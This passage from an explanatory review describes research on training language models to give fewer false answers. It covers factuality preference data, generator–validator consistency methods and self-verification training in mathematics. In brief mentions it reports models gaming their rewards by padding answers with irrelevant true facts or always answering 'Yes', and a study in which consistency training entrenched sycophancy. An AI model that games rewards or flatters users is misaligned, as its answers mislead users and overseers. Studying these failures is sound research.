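| Llama-2, Wikipedia pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.7% |
| Llama-2, confidence pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 29.6% |

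With the Wikipedia pairs, errors fell and correct claims rose in all four comparisons, so the models did not become more accurate simply by saying less. With the confidence pairs, the biographies also lost some correct claims, so part of that improvement came from leaving things out. When people checked Llama-1's biographies, they judged 58% of the claims accurate after imitation and 85% after training on the Wikipedia pairs. The gains were smaller when training started from Llama-2's chat version, which had already been through preference training. Its wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

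Because the test covered new people and conditions, these gains must come from better access to stored facts or a better choice of claims. The trained models wrote more plainly and less conversationally, sometimes listing facts out of chronological order, so they may have replaced storytelling with facts. Counting claims doesn't show whether the facts also became vaguer, because "She was a musician" and "she joined the orchestra in 1974" each count as one correct claim, although the first is much easier to get right.

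Tian and colleagues describe all the texts as samples from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was apparently trained on Llama-1's answers. It still improved more than Llama-1 did. *FLAME* (2024) built pairs similarly, by comparing the FActScores of ten biographies for each name.

### More true claims in less useful answers

The strongest of the later experiments on long answers, reported in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), measured usefulness as well as truth. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering questions that call for detailed factual replies. They sampled ten responses to each question, checked the claims against web search results, and first trained the model to imitate the responses with the highest share of supported claims. They then trained it further with either DPO or reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over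 six tests. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation improved accuracy partly by making the model write less, with a quarter fewer supported claims per answer. DPO brought the number of supported claims back up, but the judge preferred the original model's answers most of the time. The researchers had already required the two responses in each pair to be within 10% of each other in length, because true responses tend to be shorter and DPO otherwise teaches the model to write briefly.

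Their experiments with different rewards suggest that training only for factual accuracy can make answers less relevant. When the reward covered only the share of supported claims, the win rate was 43.5%. Also rewarding the number of supported claims raised the share to 74.5% and the number to 38.3, but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it said that he practised immigration law and then gave a long list of facts about immigration law. The reinforcement learning in the table avoided this by also rewarding answers that a judge preferred to the original model's.

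So even a rise in true claims doesn't prove that answers have become more informative. This is less of a concern for the 2023 experiments, where nearly all the claims in the biographies were relevant and GPT-3.5 checked the relevance of the medical ones. The evidence for the 2025 gains has two other weaknesses. The trained model reasoned before answering and the original did not, which may account for some of the improvement. The researchers also used versions of the same claim-checking system for training and testing, without a human check.

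### Ready-made responses with factual labels

Ordinary preference data can reward falsehoods, because people may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a terse right one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, tried to correct this in a large set of existing chat comparisons. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as factual or not, and a language model wrote additional false versions of factual responses. Whenever a false response was preferred to a factual one, the researchers swapped the two. They also changed the loss for pairs with one factual and one false response:

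Loss = −log σ( β (m − λ) )

Here m is how much the factual response has gained on the false one in log probability, and λ is set to 100. In ordinary DPO, where λ = 0, the training signal weakens as soon as the factual response starts to gain. The new loss keeps that signal near full strength until the gain approaches 100. The table shows the share of written answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

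| Model | Before | Standard DPO | With factual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models less factual. The new method made six of them more factual than before training, all but the smaller Gemma. But GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the test, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it rates highly. The scores also ignore how many claims an answer makes, so some answers may have scored higher because they became vaguer. Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful.

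### What the successful pairs have in common

In these experiments, training on a model's own answers, which is often recommended, looks useful but not essential. Llama-2 improved when trained on texts by Llama-1, and most of the chat responses with factual labels were ready-made. But Llama-3 began to comply with unsafe requests after training on its own refusals. Labels that reflect the truth and a clear difference between the two answers seem to matter more. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, for example, required the two answers' shares of supported claims to differ by at least 10 percentage points.

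The evidence for adding an imitation term is stronger, at least when the true answer starts out unlikely, because *PretrainRL* compared training with and without one on the same facts. Training a model to imitate good answers before DPO, as several of these studies did, may provide some of the same benefit.

All the gains in writing came from training on pairs of full-text answers. None of the studies compared these with pairs of answer letters. But training GLM4-9B to imitate answer letters did not improve its open answers in the exam-question experiment, and there is little reason to expect more from training a model to prefer one letter to another.

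### Choosing one answer from several

DPO has to split a four-option question into three pairs. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, extend the method to a single choice from a whole set, and also to rankings of the best few. In the simplest version, the loss is

Loss = −log [ exp r(x, y⁺) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ]

where r is the implicit reward and the sum covers all the answers in the set. With two answers this is ordinary DPO. With four, the wrong answer that currently has the highest reward gets the strongest push downwards, so training concentrates on the distractor that has gained most.

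The formula suits exam questions well, but it doesn't remove the risk of displacement. If training cut the probability of all four options to a tenth, every reward would fall by the same amount and the loss wouldn't change. In the 2025 experiments, which used two chat models, the method beat pairwise methods on two tests of general conversation, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The 2026 version of *Beyond Pairwise* adds a third model and tests outside the training distribution. The tests of general conversation don't measure factual recall, so it remains unknown whether training on a choice among several full-text answers would improve the factual accuracy of written answers more than training on pairs does.

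## Training a model's answers and judgements to agree

Preference training needs someone to label which answer is true. Several research groups have tried to replace some or all of those labels with the model's own judgements. If a model writes "Blur" but picks Oasis when it sees both names, training it until the two responses match might correct the written answer, but it might also teach the model to pick Blur. Researchers call the model a generator when it writes an answer and a validator when it judges one, and they call the agreement between the two generator–validator consistency.

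### How often a model agrees with itself

The simplest way to measure agreement is to have a model answer a question and then ask it whether its answer is correct. But a model that always replied "yes" would get a perfect score. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, designed two tests that such a model would fail.

In one test, the prompt randomly asks a model for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and the model then judges whether the answer is correct. Its answer and judgement agree if it accepts an answer it was asked to get right or rejects one it was asked to get wrong. In the other test, the model chooses between two texts shown in random order. For trivia questions, it first writes one correct answer and one misleading answer, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name, and then tries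 to pick the correct one. Random judgements would agree with the answers half the time in either test.

In June 2023, GPT-4's answers agreed with its own later judgements 76% of the time on average across five tasks. The rate was 52% on a task that required writing in an assigned persona and 95% on trivia questions, so there was little inconsistency left to remove on factual questions. The test doesn't check whether the answers are true, so if a model writes "John" as the correct answer and later picks John, that counts as agreement even if John is wrong.

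### Training on the answers that pass

The training method that Li and colleagues propose, consistency fine-tuning, needs questions but no answer key:

1. The model answers each question and then judges the answer, as in the tests above.
2. The researchers discard every case in which the answer and the judgement disagree.
3. They fine-tune the original model to imitate both the answers and the judgements that remain.
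4. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of answers and judgements, and the researchers repeat the process, again starting from the original model.

The loss in the third step is ordinary imitation in both formats:

Loss = −log P(answer | question) − log P(judgement | question, answer)

Li and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on six tasks. They report that agreement rose from 60% to 93%, but the 60% comes from prompts without worked reasoning. The training experiments used worked reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks. With that setup, agreement was 65% before training, 93% after two rounds and 94% after three.

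Written answers also improved on average, by 16% according to Li and colleagues' abstract and 14% according to the body of the paper. After the second round, more than half of the gain came from the persona task, where the score rose from 42% to 86%. The gain on knowledge questions was much smaller. The table shows the results on TriviaQA, in per cent.

| Training of Alpaca-30B | Agreement | Written answers correct | Right choice between two answers |
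|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| All its own responses, unfiltered | 74.8 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Agreeing responses, round 1 | 92.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Agreeing responses, round 2 | 96.8 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Agreeing responses, round 3 | 96.4 | 67.5 | 69.6 |

Three rounds of training raised agreement between answers and judgements by more than 16 points and written accuracy by about one point. Training on all the responses, including those where the two disagreed, did slightly better on written answers than training on the filtered set. The method's distinctive step, filtering out the responses that disagreed, therefore gave no benefit for written facts.

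A possible reason is that filtering improved the arithmetic data much more than the trivia data. On arithmetic, 66% of the model's answers were correct before filtering and 83% afterwards. On trivia, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose only from 0.39 to 0.41, so agreement was a poor sign that an answer was right. Li and colleagues explain that when a model is much better at answering than at judging, or the reverse, the agreeing pairs mostly reflect the stronger skill, and only the weaker one improves. On trivia the model was weaker at judging. As a validator, it chose correctly between two answers 65.4% of the time, which is 0.31 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1.

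The smaller Alpaca-7B fared worse. After consistency fine-tuning, its agreement on trivia rose from 68.5% to 75.6%, and its accuracy at choosing between two answers rose from 59.8% to 75.3%, but its score on written answers fell from 62.6% to 50.4%. Changes in wording may account for part of the drop, but a developer who measured only agreement and choice accuracy would have thought the training had worked.

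Using true/false judgements instead of a choice between two answers didn't help either. The accuracy of Alpaca-30B's written answers went from 66.3% to 66.0%.

### Moving the judgements towards the answers

Measuring agreement only on the answers a model writes leaves out the answers it could have written but didn't. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares writing and judging over lists of candidate answers. Each candidate gets two scores, one for how likely the model is to write it and one for how likely the model is to reply "Yes" when asked if it is correct. The correlation between the two scores measures the model's consistency. For example, Gemma-2-2B was more likely to continue "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" than with any other word, but replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

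Their main method, also called RankAlign, takes two question–answer pairs whose writing scores clearly differ. It then trains the model to reply "Yes" more readily to the pair with the higher writing score:

Loss = −log σ( β [log P(Yes | q₁, a₁) − log P(Yes | q₂, a₂)] )

Here a₁ is the answer the model is more likely to give to its question. The formula resembles DPO, but it compares the same word, "Yes", after two different prompts and leaves out the frozen starting model.

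RankAlign's loss contains no information about which answer is true. If a model is very likely to answer the Boardwalk question with "Blur", RankAlign makes it more likely to judge that answer correct. The method adjusts the judgements to match the answers, and the answers change only because the same weights produce both.

This training raised the correlation by an average of 31.8 points on a scale of 100, but the higher correlation did not make the judgements more useful. On TriviaQA, the correlation for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 13 to 70, while the share of correct answers that the model accepted fell from 100% to 5%. This can happen because the loss rewards only ranking the answers in the right order, which the model can do and still output "No" for nearly all of them.

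The researchers also tried the opposite direction, using the model's judgements to rank the answers and then training the model to change how likely it is to write each one. This is the version that could improve what the model writes. The next table shows its effect on TriviaQA, using the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer's first token. A question scores 100 if that token is the model's most likely one, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on.

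| Training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 47.3 | 54.6 |
| Judgements follow answers (RankAlign) | 9.6 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Answers follow judgements | 17.0 | 20.2 | 37.7 |
| Imitating correct answers and verdicts | 59.3 | 63.8 | 58.2 |

Training the models to make their answers match their judgements made all three much worse at writing correct answers, while training by plain imitation improved them. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the validator's probabilities contains too little information to guide the generator, whose probabilities may be better calibrated.

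The training data is another likely cause. Every TriviaQA answer in it was correct, so each training pair lowered one correct answer relative to a correct answer to another question. The data for questions about categories, such as whether poodles are mammals, also included wrong answers. On those questions, the same method raised the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers from 19.4 to 43.1 for Gemma and from 9.7 to 49.6 for Llama. Imitation raised it further, to over 70, but also moved wrong answers up the ranking, which the other method hardly did.

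### Correcting for how common an answer is

In a follow-up, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to using a model's judgements to improve its writing. They argue that earlier attempts aligned the wrong quantity. Their example is the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", which has seven correct answers. A good validator should accept both helium and oganesson, but a good generator should write helium more often because people mention it far more. An answer's probability reflects both whether it is correct and how common it is, so forcing probabilities to match the validator's verdicts will distort one or the other.

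Their method, called FLORA, removes the effect of commonness by comparing two requests, one for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Its derivation treats the model as a rational speaker that is unsure which answers are correct but never contradicts its own view. Let V be the probability that an answer is correct, according to the model. Let a be the chance that the model gives this answer when asked for a correct one, if it takes the answer to be correct. Let b be the chance that the model gives it when asked for an incorrect one, if it takes the answer to be incorrect. Then

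P(answer | asked for a correct one) = V · a

P(answer | asked for an incorrect one) = (1 − V) · b

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = [P(answer | asked for a correct one) / P(answer | asked for an incorrect one)] · (b / a)

Both a and b depend on how common the answer is. If they are about equal, the last factor disappears, and the ratio of the two writing probabilities equals the validator's odds that the answer is correct. The logarithm of this ratio is the corrected score:

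s(x, y) = log P(y | asked for a correct one) − log P(y | asked for an incorrect one)

The table works this through with invented numbers.

| Answer | V | a = b | Written when asked for a noble gas | Written when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 99% | 30% | 29.7% | 0.3% | 99 |
| Oganesson | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.001% | 99 |
| Nitrogen | 10% | 20% | 2% | 18% | 0.11 |

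Nitrogen scores about 20 times higher than oganesson on the first writing probability alone. On the ratio, helium and oganesson score the same, and nitrogen scores far lower.

The assumption that a equals b is doubtful, because there are many more incorrect answers than correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate b/a even in simple cases. The problem is limited, though, because FLORA only compares answers to the same question, and a factor shared by all of them would not change their order. The assumption would matter if some answers were much more likely to appear as mistakes than as correct answers.

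The researchers estimate the second term of the score in two ways. The first prompts the model for an incorrect answer. The second requires less computation and uses the probability of the answer's text without any question, much like one of the standard corrections for cloze scores.

Training then works as follows. For each question, the model judges a set of candidate answers, and the researchers form pairs in which the validator clearly prefers one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. The loss is

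Loss = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ) + λ₁ · L(correct answers) + λ₂ · L(correct verdicts)

The first term trains the generator to rank the answers as the validator does. The other two, which apply only to labelled examples, train the model to imitate correct answers and correct yes/no verdicts. If a candidate answer has a label, the label overrides the validator, so the researchers use the answer as y⁺ only if it is correct and as y⁻ only if it is wrong.

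FLORA therefore needs more outside input than consistency fine-tuning does. Someone has to supply candidate answers and label at least some of them, and the validator must already be fairly good. The researchers dropped any combination of model and task where the validator scored below a minimum.

### Better rankings, but no test of the answer given

They measured success mainly by *generator AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher generator score than a randomly chosen wrong answer to the same question. Random scores give 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. Apart from how it treats ties, this is what Gekhman and colleagues called K. The minimum for validators was 65 on the same scale.

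The three tasks were following detailed writing instructions, completing Python functions, and naming members of a category. The "Agreeing examples" row adapts the method of Li and colleagues to fixed lists of answers. The "RankAlign loss" row uses a ranking loss without the correction for commonness or the imitation terms.

| Training | Instructions: Gemma-2-9B | Instructions: Qwen-3.5-9B | Code: Gemma-4-31B | Code: Qwen-3.5-9B | Categories: Gemma-2-9B | Categories: Qwen-3.5-9B |
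|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 81.2 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.4 | 73.1 | 84.5 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| Agreeing examples | 58.7 | 69.8 | 74.9 | 92.6 | 85.3 | 80.1 |
| RankAlign loss | 74.9 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 88.2 |
| FLORA, text without question | 85.1 | 79.6 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| FLORA, request for wrong answer | 60.8 | 66.0 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 92.3 | 88.2 |

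The better of FLORA's two versions came first in four of the six columns and tied for first in another. But which version was better varied by column, and on instructions the worse one left both models below their starting scores. On code, plain fine-tuning of Qwen beat both versions by at least 5 points.

Training on agreeing examples lowered Gemma's score on instructions from 78.2 to 58.7. The method was designed to make the model's answers and judgements agree, but it almost eliminated the correlation between them, which fell from 35.5 to 0.8.

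Category membership is the closest of the three tasks to recalling facts. The generator completes a sentence such as "An example of a vehicle is a", and the validator judges whether a given thing is a kind of vehicle. The researchers trained on some categories and tested on ten others. Conditions were good for the method because the validators were much better than the generators from the start. The validators had AUROC scores of about 95, while the generators scored 81 for Gemma and 74 for Qwen.

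FLORA raised Gemma's score by 11 points, but plain fine-tuning on the labelled examples raised it by 7. FLORA scored 0.9 points higher than the RankAlign loss, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. Correcting for commonness during training accounted for only 1.6 points on this task.

Part of the improvement in scores also comes from a correction for commonness, which the researchers applied when testing every model, including the untrained ones. For the untrained Gemma, the correction alone raised the AUROC on categories from 66.9 to 81.2, so a generator's corrected scores can improve without any change in what it writes. The theorem of Razin and colleagues supports a similar caution about implicit rewards, which also compare two probabilities.

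Rodriguez and colleagues state this limit. They do not show an effect on the answer the model gives when it picks its most likely token at each step. They do show that the validator kept its accuracy, and they take this to rule out likelihood displacement, the side effect of preference training in which preferred answers become less likely. But a validator's accuracy doesn't measure how likely the model is to write the preferred answers. We would learn little about obscure facts even from a test of the written answers, since most models can already name a vehicle.

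### Spotting a faulty question and answering it anyway

Some false statements come from the question. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks about the role of enthalpy in metalworking. Quenching and tempering are different heat treatments. GPT-4 pointed out the error when asked whether the question had a problem, but when simply asked to answer, it explained enthalpy without correcting the false premise.

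To see how common this is, they collected over 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students. Some contain a contradiction or a false premise, while others lack necessary information or make no sense. The test set has 1,000 questions that two annotators independently judged unsolvable as written. The table shows the percentage of questions where models pointed out the fault.

| Model | Asked whether the question is faulty | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint |
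|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.0 | 10.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 34.9 | 48.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 75.2 | 10.2 | 27.8 |

The first column of scores probably overstates how well the models judge, because every test question was faulty and a model that labelled all questions faulty would score 100%. But the models also had to explain the fault, and many of their explanations were specific.

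Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model had identified a fault only when asked about it. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the numbers made sense. In another 25%, it answered the sound part of the question and ignored the rest. In about 12%, it gave a helpful-sounding reply to a question it had elsewhere called incoherent.

Their remedy, called DeIllusionLLM, trains the model to decide whether to answer or object before it writes anything else:

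1. The model answers each training question in the usual way.
2. The same model, asked whether the question is faulty, writes a verdict and a reason.
3. Each question becomes two training examples, an answer that begins with a marker for "answer" and a verdict that begins with a marker for "diagnose".
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on both, counting the loss on the marker separately so that a long text doesn't drown it out. Answers get a weight of 0.6 and diagnoses a weight of 1.

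When the trained model receives a new question, it first writes one of the markers and then continues accordingly. The method is a form of self-distillation because the model learns from its own outputs. It requires a large collection of faulty questions and a model that can already recognise the faults, but no correct answers.

Without a hint, Qwen2.5-72B pointed out the fault in 67.8% of the test questions after this training, up from 10.8%. A hint in the prompt had raised the score to 40.1% before this training, so about half of the gain was available without it. Training on GPT-4's outputs instead gave only 42.7%, possibly because GPT-4 was the weaker judge. Qwen's scores on two sets of questions without faults barely changed, from 42.8% to 41.7% on judging causes and from 34.2% to 33.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

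The training method does little to teach the model to tell faulty questions from sound ones, because nearly all the training questions were at least suspect and each came with both markers. With weights of 1 and 0.6, a model that ignored the question could minimise the loss on the marker by choosing to diagnose 62.5% of the time (1/1.6). In a breakdown of one trained version's responses, it chose to diagnose 54% of the faulty questions, 32% of the questions about causes and 20% of those in GPQA. It therefore distinguished the sets to some extent, though the sound questions also differed in format. On the questions about causes, 13% of its responses reported a nonexistent fault.

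This is still the clearest case in which making a model's writing agree with its judgement reduced misleading answers. The improvement came from the model objecting to bad questions, and it doesn't show that the model could recall more facts. Some errors remained. When a question listed only wrong options, the trained model often picked the closest one. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such questions usually have one right option, and more training on ordinary multiple-choice exams could reinforce the habit.

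### When agreement leads to truth

The case for training on agreement depends on how often the validator accepts the model's wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its validator accepts 80% of the correct answers, so 48 of them stay in the training data. If the validator also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 12 of those stay too, and the accuracy of the data rises from 60% to 80%. If it accepts 75% of the wrong answers, 30 stay, and the accuracy is only 62%. Li and colleagues found something like the first case for arithmetic and the second for trivia.

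Arithmetic allows this kind of check because a model can redo a calculation in a different way. Li and colleagues compare their method to co-training, an older technique in which two classifiers learn from different views of the same examples and label data for each other. But for a fact such as the first gig at the Boardwalk, the generator and the validator use the same stored associations. If earlier training linked the club to Blur, the generator is likely to answer Blur and the validator is likely to accept it.

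The RankAlign experiments include an example of a model that agrees with its own answers without being accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on agreeing examples from TriviaQA, after which it confirmed 99.9% of its own answers, up from 80.9%. Its mean reciprocal rank was 59.3, so the first token of the reference answer was its most likely token on at most 59% of the questions. Some of the other answers were probably correct in different words, but the model must have confirmed many that were wrong. It had seen only correct answers in training and may have learned to always reply "Yes", a strategy that Li and colleagues designed their tests to detect.

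*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a related proof about agreement among a model's own answers. If training rewards whichever answer appears most often in a group of attempts, the answer with the highest initial probability approaches a probability of 1, whether or not it is true. Fan and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in this way on four-option questions. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes methods that intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

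Researchers can also reward variety to stop a model from settling on one answer. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus for rare answers achieves this in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) if it is added to the reward before the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, but not if it is added afterward. Maintaining several answers preserves the chance of recovering the true one, but doesn't identify it.

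The broadest argument for this kind of training comes from Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They propose that developers should score groups of related responses together instead of scoring each response alone. In their notation, a function φ gives a higher value to responses that fit together, and training maximises

L(θ) + λ E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

where L(θ) is an ordinary training objective based on correct data or rewards, and λ sets the weight of consistency. Paraphrases of a question should get the same answer, statements that contradict each other should get opposite verdicts, and a model's answers should match its own judgements of them. Their main argument is practical. Checking whether two responses fit together is often easier than writing down the right response to each prompt, and a language model can do much of the checking.

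Pres and colleagues include L(θ) because consistency alone isn't enough. A model could satisfy φ trivially, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They also note that self-improvement relies on good responses being easier to verify than to produce. Recent measurements support the idea that verification is easier for some facts, but Alpaca-30B's validator was weak, so a developer can't assume it.

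One of their examples shows why the ordinary objective matters for truth. They imagine teaching a model that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, then requiring its other beliefs about Japanese history to be consistent with that. Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, so a model that met the requirement perfectly would reject true statements about all four, and its consistency score would not reveal the errors.

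*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Consistency training reduced some erratic faults, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but strengthened more coherent ones, especially sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers recommend correcting such faults before training for consistency. For factual errors, the equivalent would be to correct widespread misconceptions first, since a model that repeats a misconception in every format is already consistent. That correction has to come from a source outside the model, such as an answer key, a search result or a person.

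## Training models to check answers: gains in mathematics and the doubt about facts

Researchers can also use an answer key to train a model to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is right. In mathematics, models trained this way have also become better at writing solutions. In one study, they became about as good as models that had practised solving problems. These are the most encouraging results so far for training on judgements, but a mathematical solution contains much more for a checker to examine than a short factual answer, such as the name of a band.

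### How a model learns to check its own solutions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model attempts 128 problems, eight times each.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key and labels the attempt right or wrong.
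3. The program discards malformed and overlong attempts, along with every problem the model never solved. From the rest it picks 128 attempts at varied problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model reads each problem with the chosen attempt, reasons about it and gives a verdict. It earns a reward if the verdict matches the label.

The reward never depends on whether the model solves a problem. As with rewards for picking options, the model can earn it by guessing, and here a guess is right half the time.

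The checking prompt apparently includes the model's solution but not the reasoning that led to it. If that solution is little more than a final answer such as "21", the model has almost nothing to inspect and must largely solve the problem again to judge it. Training the model to check answers would then also give it a good deal of practice at solving problems.

### Checking compared with solving

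For comparison, the researchers trained the same models for the same 1,000 steps with a reward for solving the problems. They also alternated the two kinds of training, with a phase of checking after every few steps of solving. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts.

| Model | Practice | AMC23 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | Average |
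|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solving | 30.5 | 12.4 | 20.6 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 20.2 |
| 1.5B | Checking | 33.0 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 54.6 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 21.7 |
| 1.5B | Alternating | 36.4 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 54.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 22.7 |
| 3B | Solving | 50.9 | 17.0 | 27.4 | 59.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 28.5 |
| 3B | Checking | 46.7 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 65.6 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 29.5 |
| 3B | Alternating | 47.7 | 18.7 | 30.2 | 64.5 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 29.4 |
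| 7B | Solving | 65.3 | 25.3 | 37.8 | 70.9 | 16.3 | 18.1 | 38.9 |
| 7B | Checking | 59.7 | 25.2 | 39.8 | 74.7 | 19.4 | 11.7 | 38.4 |
| 7B | Alternating | 68.0 | 26.0 | 39.0 | 72.9 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 40.3 |

The two smaller models scored higher on average after training to check answers than after training to solve problems, while the largest scored half a point lower. All three scored higher with checking on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of problems each. The clearest losses from checking were on AMC23 and AIME25, which have only 40 and 30 problems, so some of those losses may be noise. Training to check also led to shorter solutions. The largest model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training to solve.

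The table leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training helped. A separate test of the smallest model, which took a majority vote over repeated attempts, gives some idea. The untrained version solved 52.2% of MATH500, the version trained to solve problems 54.2%, and the version trained to check answers 55.2%. On OlympiadBench the figures were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Training to check added about three points, but the training it was compared with had added only one or two.

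Alternating the two tasks gave the best average for the smallest and largest models. For the middle model, checking alone did just as well as alternating. Two other combinations were weaker. Training for 400 steps on checking and then 600 on solving gave averages of 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. Mixing both tasks within every step gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%. Neither combination improved on solving alone for the 7-billion-parameter model.

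### Learning to solve did less for checking

Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions written by another model. Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judging accuracy (from 45.6% to 46.0%) and lowered the middle-sized model's from 59.8% to 55.2%. Training to check solutions raised the two models' accuracies to 62.3% and 65.7%. The researchers conclude that learning to check helps with solving, but not the reverse. But training their largest model to solve problems raised its judging accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% it reached after training to check solutions.

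*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives further reason to doubt a strict one-way rule. Among models trained with reinforcement learning on different subjects, those that solved more problems also tended to judge final answers better (a correlation of 0.63), although their ability to check solutions step by step could get worse.

Another experiment suggests how practice at checking improves solutions. The researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then had models continue them. The model trained to check recovered from the mistakes more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve. It seems to have learned to notice and correct errors while writing.

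Newer models may gain less from being trained to check answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 1–2% of Qwen2.5's solutions and 96% of those from its successor, Qwen3. The checking experiments therefore used models that rarely checked their work unprompted.

### Writing criticism instead of solutions

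A year earlier, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had reported larger gains from supervised training. They took 50,000 questions from educational websites, about two-thirds of them mathematical, with answers that were often wrong. GPT-4o wrote a criticism of each answer, which pointed out flaws, suggested improvements and judged whether the answer was correct. The model learned to write the criticism:

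Loss = −log P(criticism | question, answer)

At test time it simply answered the question, without criticising anything. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, in per cent.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o had approved | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
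| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Writing GPT-4o's criticisms | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same questions and the same teacher. Training on criticisms scored 3.5, 11.8 and 6.7 points higher. Extra text doesn't explain the advantage, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.2% when trained on criticisms about as long as ordinary answers. Mixing in 50,000 good solutions to imitate lowered the score from 57.1% to 54.8%, and training on them afterwards lowered it to 51.6%.

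Wang and colleagues read 50 of the criticisms and found errors in about a fifth. When models criticised and revised their own answers at test time, they did worse than when they answered directly, because they missed errors and objected to correct steps. This suggests that the models gained more from the mathematics in the criticisms than from a general ability to check. A criticism that explains why a step fails and how to repair it teaches much of what a solution would.

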